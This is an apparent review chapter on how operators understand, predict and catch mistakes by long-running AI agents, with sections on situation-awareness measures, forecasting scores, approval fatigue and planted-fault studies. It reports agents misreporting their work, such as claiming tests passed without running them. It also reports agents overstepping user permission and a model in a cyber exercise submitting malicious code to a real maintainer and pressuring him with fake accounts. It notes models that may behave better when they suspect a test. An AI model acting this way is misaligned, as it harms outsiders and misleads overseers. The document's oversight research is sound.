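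An evaluator could pause the agent's run, hide the screen and ask the operator which permission setting is active, whether any subagents are running, which files the agent has changed, and whether the agent would ask before deleting one. This can reveal when a confident operator is wrong. Its main weakness is that it tests memory. A competent operator may not bother to memorise a setting they can look up in a second, and SAGAT would score that as ignorance. Endsley reported in 1995 that short freezes did not measurably harm performance in an air combat simulation, but her pilots were at the controls the whole time. Many people who use agents do something else during the run, so calling them back for a quiz changes the awareness that the evaluator wants to measure.

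Evaluators can instead leave the displays visible and question the operator during the work, as Sarter and Woods did in their simulated flight. The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues also timed the answers in such tests. A quick correct answer suggests that the operator already knew, while a slower one suggests that they knew where to look. But a question can also alert the operator to something they had missed. Anyone asked "Will it still check with you before deleting?" will probably go and look. Mumaw and Billman discuss saving the questions for the end of the task, which avoids this hint but lets people forget things they knew at the time. They would prefer questions that come up naturally in the job. For someone operating an agent, that might be a colleague asking for a handover.

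Eye tracking can record, without interrupting the operator, whether they looked at a label after it changed and how long they had gone without looking at it before that. Mumaw and Billman list several reasons not to treat this as awareness. People's minds may wander while their eyes stay on the display, or they may be listening to a radio call. They can also look straight at something unexpected and miss it. In a well-known experiment, almost half of the viewers failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through a video while they were following the action. Eye tracking can also underestimate awareness, since a pilot can notice a movement in peripheral vision.

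A person can read a label carefully and still not know what it implies, which is one possible explanation for why the nine pilots looked at the wrong mode and left it alone. Similarly, someone can read "auto mode on" without knowing which actions auto mode allows. Agents add a problem that cockpits mostly don't have, because when compaction removes a rule, there is no label left for the operator to see.

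Mumaw and Billman suggest that the best evidence may be what the operator does. If the automation changes to a mode that will prevent a descent and the pilot changes it back, the pilot presumably saw the label, understood it and foresaw the result. That inference is usually sound, but people also do the right thing out of habit, like the pilot who disconnected the autothrottle only because he thought it was standard procedure. Inaction is harder to interpret, because the operator may have missed the change, misunderstood it, or seen it and not minded. Leaving an agent alone is correct for most of its run, so an evaluator who relies on actions has to create a situation that calls for one. Asking the operator afterwards how the mode works helps to show whether they acted from knowledge or were lucky.

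### Is situation awareness an explanation?

Some researchers doubt that these techniques measure anything distinct enough to deserve its own name. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this criticism mainly of complacency, but also of situation awareness. An investigator finds that a crew failed to notice their falling speed, concludes that the crew had lost situation awareness, and presents that loss as the cause. The only evidence for the loss is the failure it is supposed to explain. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that such terms replace one label with another, can't be tested in a way that could prove them wrong, and get applied to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to study specific, observable aspects of performance.

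Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They pointed out that awareness differs from performance, since a person may know exactly what is going on and choose badly, or know very little and still act correctly by following a drill. Awareness can also be checked by comparing a person's answers with the recorded state of the aircraft. Theories about awareness therefore make predictions that can be proved wrong, such as how people will cope when automation that has been making decisions for them breaks down.

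The reply works when someone has measured awareness directly, because an answer given before anything goes wrong cannot be a redescription of the accident. It helps much less with accident reports, where the circular reasoning is common and nobody can question the crew at the critical moment. Even with good probes, a single score hides which questions the operator missed. An operator who answers nine questions out of ten may have missed the one about deleting files. It seems better to report the answers separately, for example that an operator knew the permission setting but did not know that the rule had gone. It then matters little whether "situation awareness" names a real mental quantity.

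### Reconstructing what a long-running agent did

An operator who comes back after several hours needs to know both the agent's current settings and what it has already done. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily, some for runs of more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One found by accident that an agent had written a sample size of 20 into an experiment that should have used 2,000. Another had confirmed that the agent followed the agreed plan, but later found an error in how it had carried out the plan.

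Most people start with the agent's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs of what coding agents did in 5,851 sessions by real developers. On average, the final report referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. A low figure is partly to be expected, because the median session had 59 actions, many of them presumably routine, and a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. A language model that was given each report and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log scored about 0.2 out of 1. A person who knows the project might do better or worse.

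The content of the reports is more worrying than their length. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan instead of what the agent had done. Their measure is coarse, since it sorts everything into six types of action and the typical report contained only four claims. But if the pattern holds up, summaries are most misleading in the runs where the operator most needs to know what changed.

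The alternative is to read the full record, which is slow and not always reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. In one run, the agent's log listed three items as added to a takeaway order. The participant read and believed the log, but the cart contained only two items.

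Better displays help people find information about what agents have done. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) quizzed eight people on what agents had done in two research tasks. Participants answered 80 percent of the questions correctly with a standard dashboard, taking 145 seconds per question, and 93 percent correctly with a new display, taking 90 seconds. One low score of 50 percent on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap. Participants could search the record as they answered, and the questions indicated where to look. The result therefore shows how easily people can retrieve a fact once someone has asked for it, but not whether they would know what to ask.

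Suh and colleagues tried to help with that harder problem by building Atlas, a display that draws a run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent rejected or postponed. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, mostly papers the agent retrieved. Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, against 3.8 for the ordinary workspace, even though the chat record also included the rejected directions.

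However, these are ratings, and nobody scored whether the participants had understood the runs correctly. The difference matters because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display on 12 people and found that they located errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display.

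Another AI model could read the record for the operator, but long records are hard for models too. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, took 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. They gave models the record up to that point and asked them to identify the decision and the evidence for it. Averaged over three models, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 percent of cases for the shortest third of the records, but only 42 percent for the longest third. The longer sessions may also have been harder in other ways. Organising the record by activity improved the results at every length, but the models still missed many decisions.

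### Why nobody can list all of an agent's modes

Engineers specify each of an autopilot's modes, along with the conditions for entering and leaving it, so a complete list is possible even if the pilots don't know it. The software around an agent is similar. If each of the six parts of the state had three possible values, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many for a person to learn but few enough for a computer to check by Degani's method.

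This count doesn't work for instructions in ordinary language, because any sentence can create a new mode. An operator might write "ask me before deleting anything from a client, unless it's a newsletter", which creates a mode that no engineer specified and no status bar displays. Any later sentence might also end the mode. If the operator writes "looks good, carry on", that may cancel the rule, approve one deletion, or just be polite.

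Anthropic's classifier judges whether the user authorised an agent's action. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Even with the user's exact words, the classifier could not reliably determine which permissions were in force.

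This also limits what a SAGAT-style test can score. Software can record the permission setting, the number of subagents and the text in the context window, so an evaluator can mark an operator's answers about them right or wrong. But no variable records whether the model still treats an instruction from two hours ago as binding. To find out, the evaluator has to put the agent in a situation where the instruction applies and watch what it does.

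Operators can reduce the problem by enforcing important rules in software rather than in the conversation. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks a particular tool applies in every permission setting, including the one that skips almost all other checks. A state diagram can capture such a rule, but the rule has to name a tool or a command. It can forbid the agent to delete any mail, but it can't limit the ban to mail the operator might still need.

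## Predicting what the agent will do

Software rules can block some actions, but the operator still has to predict which of the remaining actions the agent will take. Researchers use "predictability" to mean at least four things: the operator's forecasts are accurate, the operator feels able to forecast, the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, and the agent can predict its own failures.

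Any of these four can be present without the others. Summer Yue presumably felt able to predict OpenClaw after weeks with a test inbox, but she turned out to be wrong. An agent that deletes old newsletters on every run without asking is consistent, but it will surprise anyone who has not seen it do so. Only accurate forecasts are part of effective control. The other three matter because they can help operators forecast well or make them think they already do.

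### Scoring an operator's forecasts

To measure accuracy, an evaluator can ask the operator for probabilities before a run or before a step within it. How likely is the agent to finish the task, to ask before deleting anything, or to change a file outside the project? The question to the 737 pilots about mode indications during takeoff was a test of this kind, though without probabilities. Afterwards, the evaluator compares each forecast with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

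Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Low scores are easy to get when bad events are rare. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's runs are harmless. Someone who knows only this figure and always forecasts a 0.9 chance of a harmless run will score 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the operator with that uninformed forecaster:

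Skill = 1 − (operator's Brier score ÷ Brier score from always forecasting the base rate)

An operator who scores 0.08 has a skill of 1 − 0.08/0.09, or about 0.11. A skill of 0 means the operator does no better than always predicting the base rate, and 1 means perfect prediction. An operator who is certain that every run will be harmless is right nine times out of ten but scores 0.10, so their skill is negative.

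Predictions with a skill of only 0.11 can still be useful. Suppose ten of 100 runs do harm. The operator picks out 20 that look risky and gives each a 0.7 chance of being harmless, and gives each of the other 80 a 0.95 chance. If six of the ten harmful runs are among the 20, her Brier score is 0.08. By checking only those 20 runs, she would catch six of the ten harmful ones.

The same example shows that a few runs can change the number a lot. If only five of the harmful runs had been among the 20, her skill would have fallen by half. An evaluator therefore needs a great many ordinary runs, or a test with enough planted dangers, to tell skill from luck.

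The base rate can also be too easy a baseline. Someone who can solve a task may predict the agent's answer by working out the right answer, without knowing anything about the agent. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) demonstrates this with language models in place of human forecasters. On several datasets, the forecasting models reached agreement scores above 0.7 with the model they were predicting, although they had seen only a description of the task and the possible answers. For a similar reason, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) told people to predict the model's answer and not to give their own view of the correct one. A demanding test would compare the operator with someone who knows the work equally well but has never used this agent.

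### How well people forecast AI systems

Recent experiments have mostly asked people to predict a model's individual answers or choices, which is easier to organise than asking them to predict an agent's actions over several hours. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people predict an AI system's choices in a series of decision problems, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a further experiment, 300 people predicted other people's choices instead, and their predictions were on average substantially more accurate than the predictions about the AI.

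The explanation seems to be that people use themselves as a guide. In both experiments, participants' predictions followed their own choices, almost as closely for the AI as for other humans. This works reasonably well for predicting other people, who resemble the forecaster in many ways. It can fail without warning for an AI system, because the system's choices often look sensible enough to encourage people to compare it to themselves.

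Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, identified types of question that a language model often got wrong and taught users about them. The lessons made people better at predicting when the model was likely to err, but the study did not find that they improved the accuracy of the person and model working together, which also depends on finding the right answer when the model is wrong.

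People often lack even a rough expectation of what an agent will do. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that people trying out commercial agents generally did not know what would follow from a prompt, and hesitated because the agent might do far too much. The researchers call this "prompt gambling". Some participants split a task into single steps to control the agent more closely. Others were pleasantly surprised, including one who had expected to supply the source material for a set of slides and found that the agent did all the research. Even when the surprise is welcome, an agent that does more than its operator expected has taken actions the operator did not predict or plan for.

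### Feeling able to predict

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire for the feeling itself, that is, how far users believe they can anticipate a system's behaviour. It has six statements, each rated from 1 to 7, and the score is their average. Two statements cover each of three parts:

| Part | What it concerns | Example statement |
|---|---|---|
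| Epistemic | Whether the user has seen enough of the system | "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves." |
| Aleatory | Whether the system itself behaves consistently or at random | "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." |
| Effective | Whether, all things considered, the user can predict it | "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." |

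The first two names come from the theory of uncertainty. More observation can remove epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing whether a die is loaded, but it can't reveal how the next roll of a fair die will land.

Schuff and colleagues started with 60 candidate statements and cut them down with the help of six experts and interviews with 25 people from the intended population. They then showed each of 200 people one of five versions of an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how randomly the system behaved. Scores differed significantly in six of the ten comparisons between versions, and the other four involved smaller differences.

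People's answers to the statements were very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.961, and correlations between the three parts ranged from 0.88 to 0.90. This makes the overall score reliable, but it also suggests that people hardly distinguish between the parts. Schuff and colleagues accept that the statistics support treating the scale as one quantity, but keep the three parts for cases where they might differ. One such case would be someone who has used an erratic agent for a year.

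A second experiment tested whether people who felt able to predict a program actually could. Another 200 people saw 20 judgements by a simple program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then they predicted its labels for new sentences. The program made systematic mistakes that an attentive person could learn, such as mishandling negation. People who felt more able to predict the program tended to predict it better. But explanations of its decisions affected how predictable it felt without affecting the accuracy of people's predictions. Adding randomness made their predictions less accurate, but they did not find the program less predictable.

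The questionnaire's wording may partly explain the finding about explanations. One of its six statements is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions," and someone who has just read an explanation could agree with that more strongly and still be unable to predict what the system will do. The finding about randomness is harder to attribute to the wording, and it matters more for agents because it suggests that operators may not notice when an agent has become too erratic to predict. However, a review classifier is much simpler than an agent, so the same experiment on agents might turn out differently.

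### Agents that vary from run to run

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task. The 15 models tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks five times each. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, so the measure penalises occasional failures heavily.

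Outcome consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order, and the time and money they used also varied. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can find more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Other sources of variation remained, including rounding errors and server load, so an operator can't eliminate the variation just by changing that setting.

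This variation limits how well anyone can forecast, however long they have studied the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds at a particular task with probability p. The best possible forecast before a run is p itself, and its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaging over all tasks gives a simple floor:

Lowest possible expected Brier score = (1 − outcome consistency) ÷ 4

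Consider two agents that both succeed in 80 percent of runs. One always succeeds at four-fifths of its tasks and always fails at the rest. Its consistency is 1 and the floor is 0, so an operator who learns which tasks it fails can forecast perfectly. The other has an 80 percent chance of success on every task. Its consistency is 0.36 and the floor is 0.16, which is also the score from always forecasting 0.8, so nobody can have any skill at forecasting its success in advance. The two agents would look identical on a table of success rates.

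Most agents presumably fall between these extremes. With the same success rate and a consistency of 0.6, the floor would be 0.10 and the highest possible skill would be 1 − 0.10/0.16, or about 0.38. An operator with a skill of 0.35 would have learned almost everything there was to learn, but an evaluator who ignored the floor might conclude that the operator understood the agent poorly. Estimates from five runs per task also understate the variation, so the true floor would be about a quarter higher than the formula gives.

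The floor applies only to forecasts made before the run. An operator watching the run can revise the forecast if the agent's early steps suggest how it will turn out. The argument also applies to any yes-or-no question. If an agent asks before deleting on some runs but not on others under identical conditions, its operator can know how likely it is to ask but not whether it will ask next time.

Rewording a request can also change the result. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions without changing their meaning, some models did noticeably worse, although most handled simulated tool faults well. An operator who has learned how an agent responds to one phrasing may therefore mispredict how it will respond to another phrasing of the same request.

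### Whether the agent can tell when it will fail

An agent that reliably flagged its own likely failures would spare the operator much of this work. Rabanser and colleagues tested for this by asking each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers on calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the first two. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate, so a well-calibrated agent is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

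The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to an operator deciding which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the operator find the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, so the figures may have changed. Even so, a developer that reports only better calibration has not shown that its agent can identify its own failures.

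A confidence rating given after the work comes too late to help the operator decide whether to delegate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Agents were overconfident at all three stages, and some that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate. Surprisingly, estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

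*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of success, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Most models' predictions still distinguished likely successes from likely failures better than chance. An operator could use such predictions to rank tasks by risk, while ignoring the stated percentages.

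### Why past behaviour may not settle what happens next

Everything so far assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can infer when conditions change. They imagine an agent that uses an internal model of the world to choose the option it expects to turn out best. The observer has seen the results of each option in the original setting, and the agent's model predicts those results correctly. But the observer cannot see the model, and many models could fit the same results.

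The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one option because no model that fits the record predicts it. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all options but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous option.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the observed population, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI prefers B. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Of the original patients, 40% had that level naturally. The data include how well the treatments worked for those patients, but not how well they would have worked for the other 60% if a drug had brought their blood pressure to the same level.

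The AI's internal model has to fill that gap, and it could do so in different ways. In one model that fits the record exactly, A would help one in five of the patients on the drug and B would help four in five, so the AI would choose B. In another that fits equally well, A would help four in five and B two in five, so the AI would choose A. No further observation of the original patients could reveal which model the AI has.

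Their first theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out an option. In the simplest case, where the result is either good or bad and the observer knows nothing else about the patient, A can be ruled out in favour of B only if

P(new condition and good result, under B) + P(new condition and bad result, under A) > 1

For the blood pressure drug, the sum for ruling out A is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the sum for ruling out B is 0.2, so both remain possible. Neither probability in the formula can be larger than the frequency of the new condition. If the treatments don't affect that frequency, the observer can rule something out only if the condition was present in more than half of the observed cases.

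Testing an agent in several different settings narrows the range of possible models and can make the agent more predictable. But another theorem shows that the observer can rule out nothing if the agent learns that something has changed but not how. Information about the new setting can help the observer if the agent receives it too.

These worst-case results establish which choices are compatible with the record, not which are likely, and an operator may have good reasons to think one internal model more plausible than another. Real agents also may not maximise anything so neatly. Bellot and colleagues show that the approach still works if the agent's model is only roughly accurate or its choices only roughly optimal, though the observer can then conclude less. If the agent pursues a different goal from the one the observer has recorded, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are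 related, the observer can't use the record to predict the agent's choices.

Yue's trial had the same limit, although an email inbox is very different from the formal setting. With another month on the small test inbox, she would have become more confident but learned nothing about runs after compaction.

### Asking the agent what it would do

An operator who can't create the new situation safely can instead describe it and ask the agent what it would do. The answers contain some information, but not much about that particular agent. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about how they typically handle everyday tasks, such as what they do when they cannot meet all of a user's requirements. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals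 a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human raters saw stable differences in how cautious the models were, but the models' descriptions of their own caution did not reflect those differences.

One explanation, from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), is that models asked about themselves seem to describe how AI systems behave in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Larger models from three leading laboratories were better at predicting AI assistants in general but no better at identifying their own peculiarities. Training a model on records of its own behaviour sometimes helped, but it also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict.

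A more serious test came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was evaluating the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

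During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to test whether that belief explained its conduct. They took the compacted record from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools so that it could not harm anyone. Separately, they gave it the same record and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

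With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack, including in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still went ahead in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not check this without details of the training.

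Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm a real person, with Mythos 5 the most extreme case. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

These questions asked Mythos 5 to judge the attack, not to predict whether it would carry it out, so the replay doesn't show how accurately the model could have predicted its own conduct. It does show that an operator would be wrong to treat a sound judgement as a forecast. An operator who asked the agent whether attacking this maintainer was acceptable, and got the right answer, would have had good reason to let it continue.

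The institute also placed models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, while the later Opus 5.5 never did. Test results are weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use when the models suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether newer Claude models attacked less because their alignment had improved or because they more often suspected they were being tested.

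## Noticing that the agent has gone wrong

When a forecast misses an agent's mistake, the operator has to catch it while the agent is working or soon afterwards. Operators usually have two chances to do this, when the agent asks for permission and when it finishes the work. Researchers have tested people at both points by planting mistakes for them to find.

### A dangerous command in every session

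In August 2026 Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default in Claude Code on most plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It had compared the classifier with people in a seeded-event test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

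The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, but even a careful user would approve nearly all commands, because most are routine, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. The planted command is better evidence because it had only one right answer.

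The artificial setting may have affected the result in either direction. The testers had less reason to be careful because their own files were not at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the test gives a good estimate of the average catch rate but hardly measures individual ability. The result would look about the same whether one tester in seven caught every dangerous command or every tester caught one in seven, but only in the first case would any tester be reliable enough to supervise an agent. The drop in the catch rate over a session also comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in some other way, such as working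 faster.

The most important missing figure is how often the testers refused safe commands. Someone who refused every prompt would have scored 100 percent on this test without getting any work done. A low score could mean either that people don't recognise danger or that they have some sense of it and approve anyway.

### Seeing danger and being willing to refuse

Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. Here, the hit rate is the share of dangerous commands that the operator refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe commands that they refuse.

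In the theory, every command gives the operator some impression of danger. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for safe commands and one, with a higher average, for dangerous commands. The operator refuses whenever the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

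d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator with a d′ of 0 cannot tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The threshold's distance above the average safe command is −z(false-alarm rate), so someone who rarely refuses a safe command has a high threshold.

For the testers' false-alarm rate, 3 percent is a reasonable guess. Ordinary users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts, and nearly all of those prompts are presumably safe. This gives

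d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

Someone with this sensitivity and a threshold halfway between the two averages would refuse about 65 percent of dangerous commands and 35 percent of safe ones. If the guessed false-alarm rate is right, the testers had a weak sense of danger, and much of their poor score came from a strong reluctance to refuse. But the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on that guess. It would be 1.23 with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 0.18 with a rate of 10 percent, and zero if the testers refused safe commands as often as dangerous ones.

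Operators' reluctance to refuse commands can be reasonable. If one in every 1,000 commands awaiting approval is dangerous, an operator who refuses 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and 3 percent of safe ones would refuse about 220 safe commands for every dangerous one. That operator could understandably start approving more readily, although one deleted database might do more harm than all those interruptions.

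Without the false-alarm rate, the fall from 17 to 5 percent also has two possible explanations. Both columns on the right fit the reported refusals, and all the false-alarm rates are assumptions.

| | Early in the session | After 50 prompts, if attention fell | After 50 prompts, if people became more willing to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate (assumed) | 3% | 3% | 0.5% |
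| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Threshold | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.57 |

If the testers' attention fell, they could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one late in a session, and shorter sessions might help. If they became more willing to approve, they could still sense danger as well as before but had to be more sure of it before they refused. Rest might then do little, and making refusal less of a nuisance might work better. Both may have happened. The testers answered many ordinary prompts, so the vendor's records may well contain the false-alarm rates that would help distinguish the two explanations.

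Records from real projects show a similar change but are even harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code by human authors fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

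Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because they would expect reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents to keep inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, which counts against better agents as the whole explanation. Nobody knows which of the approved changes contained faults, so nobody can calculate a hit rate.

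### Mistakes in work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the faults themselves, so they knew exactly where each one was. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which the check did not detect. They warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

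Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but often only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example did not expose this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the correct balance is zero and the code would return the full charge.

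Participants tested something specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 cases, they did not realise what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects in other ways. An evaluator who counted tests or messages to the agent would therefore have overestimated how well participants were supervising.

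Some measures tracked whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing (62 percent against 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Both measures are flawed as warning signs because finding a defect creates more work, and some of the extra minutes probably went on fixing the code and waiting for the agent to rewrite it. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were informative only when compared with their own other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of five, for the one they caught.

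Eye movements did not reliably indicate whether a participant succeeded at a task. Across all participants, successful tasks involved fewer and smaller eye movements, but these differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish successes from failures either. These results offer little support for using eye trackers or wristbands to detect inattentive operators.

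Seeing the agent fail may sharpen people's attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. However, the second group had only six people, and task difficulty varied widely, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but it needs a larger test. Participants also improved from 28 to 51 percent after they saw the results of their first three tasks. They checked about as often but chose more relevant checks, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

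Showing people the agent's steps can also reassure them too much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked a web-browsing agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

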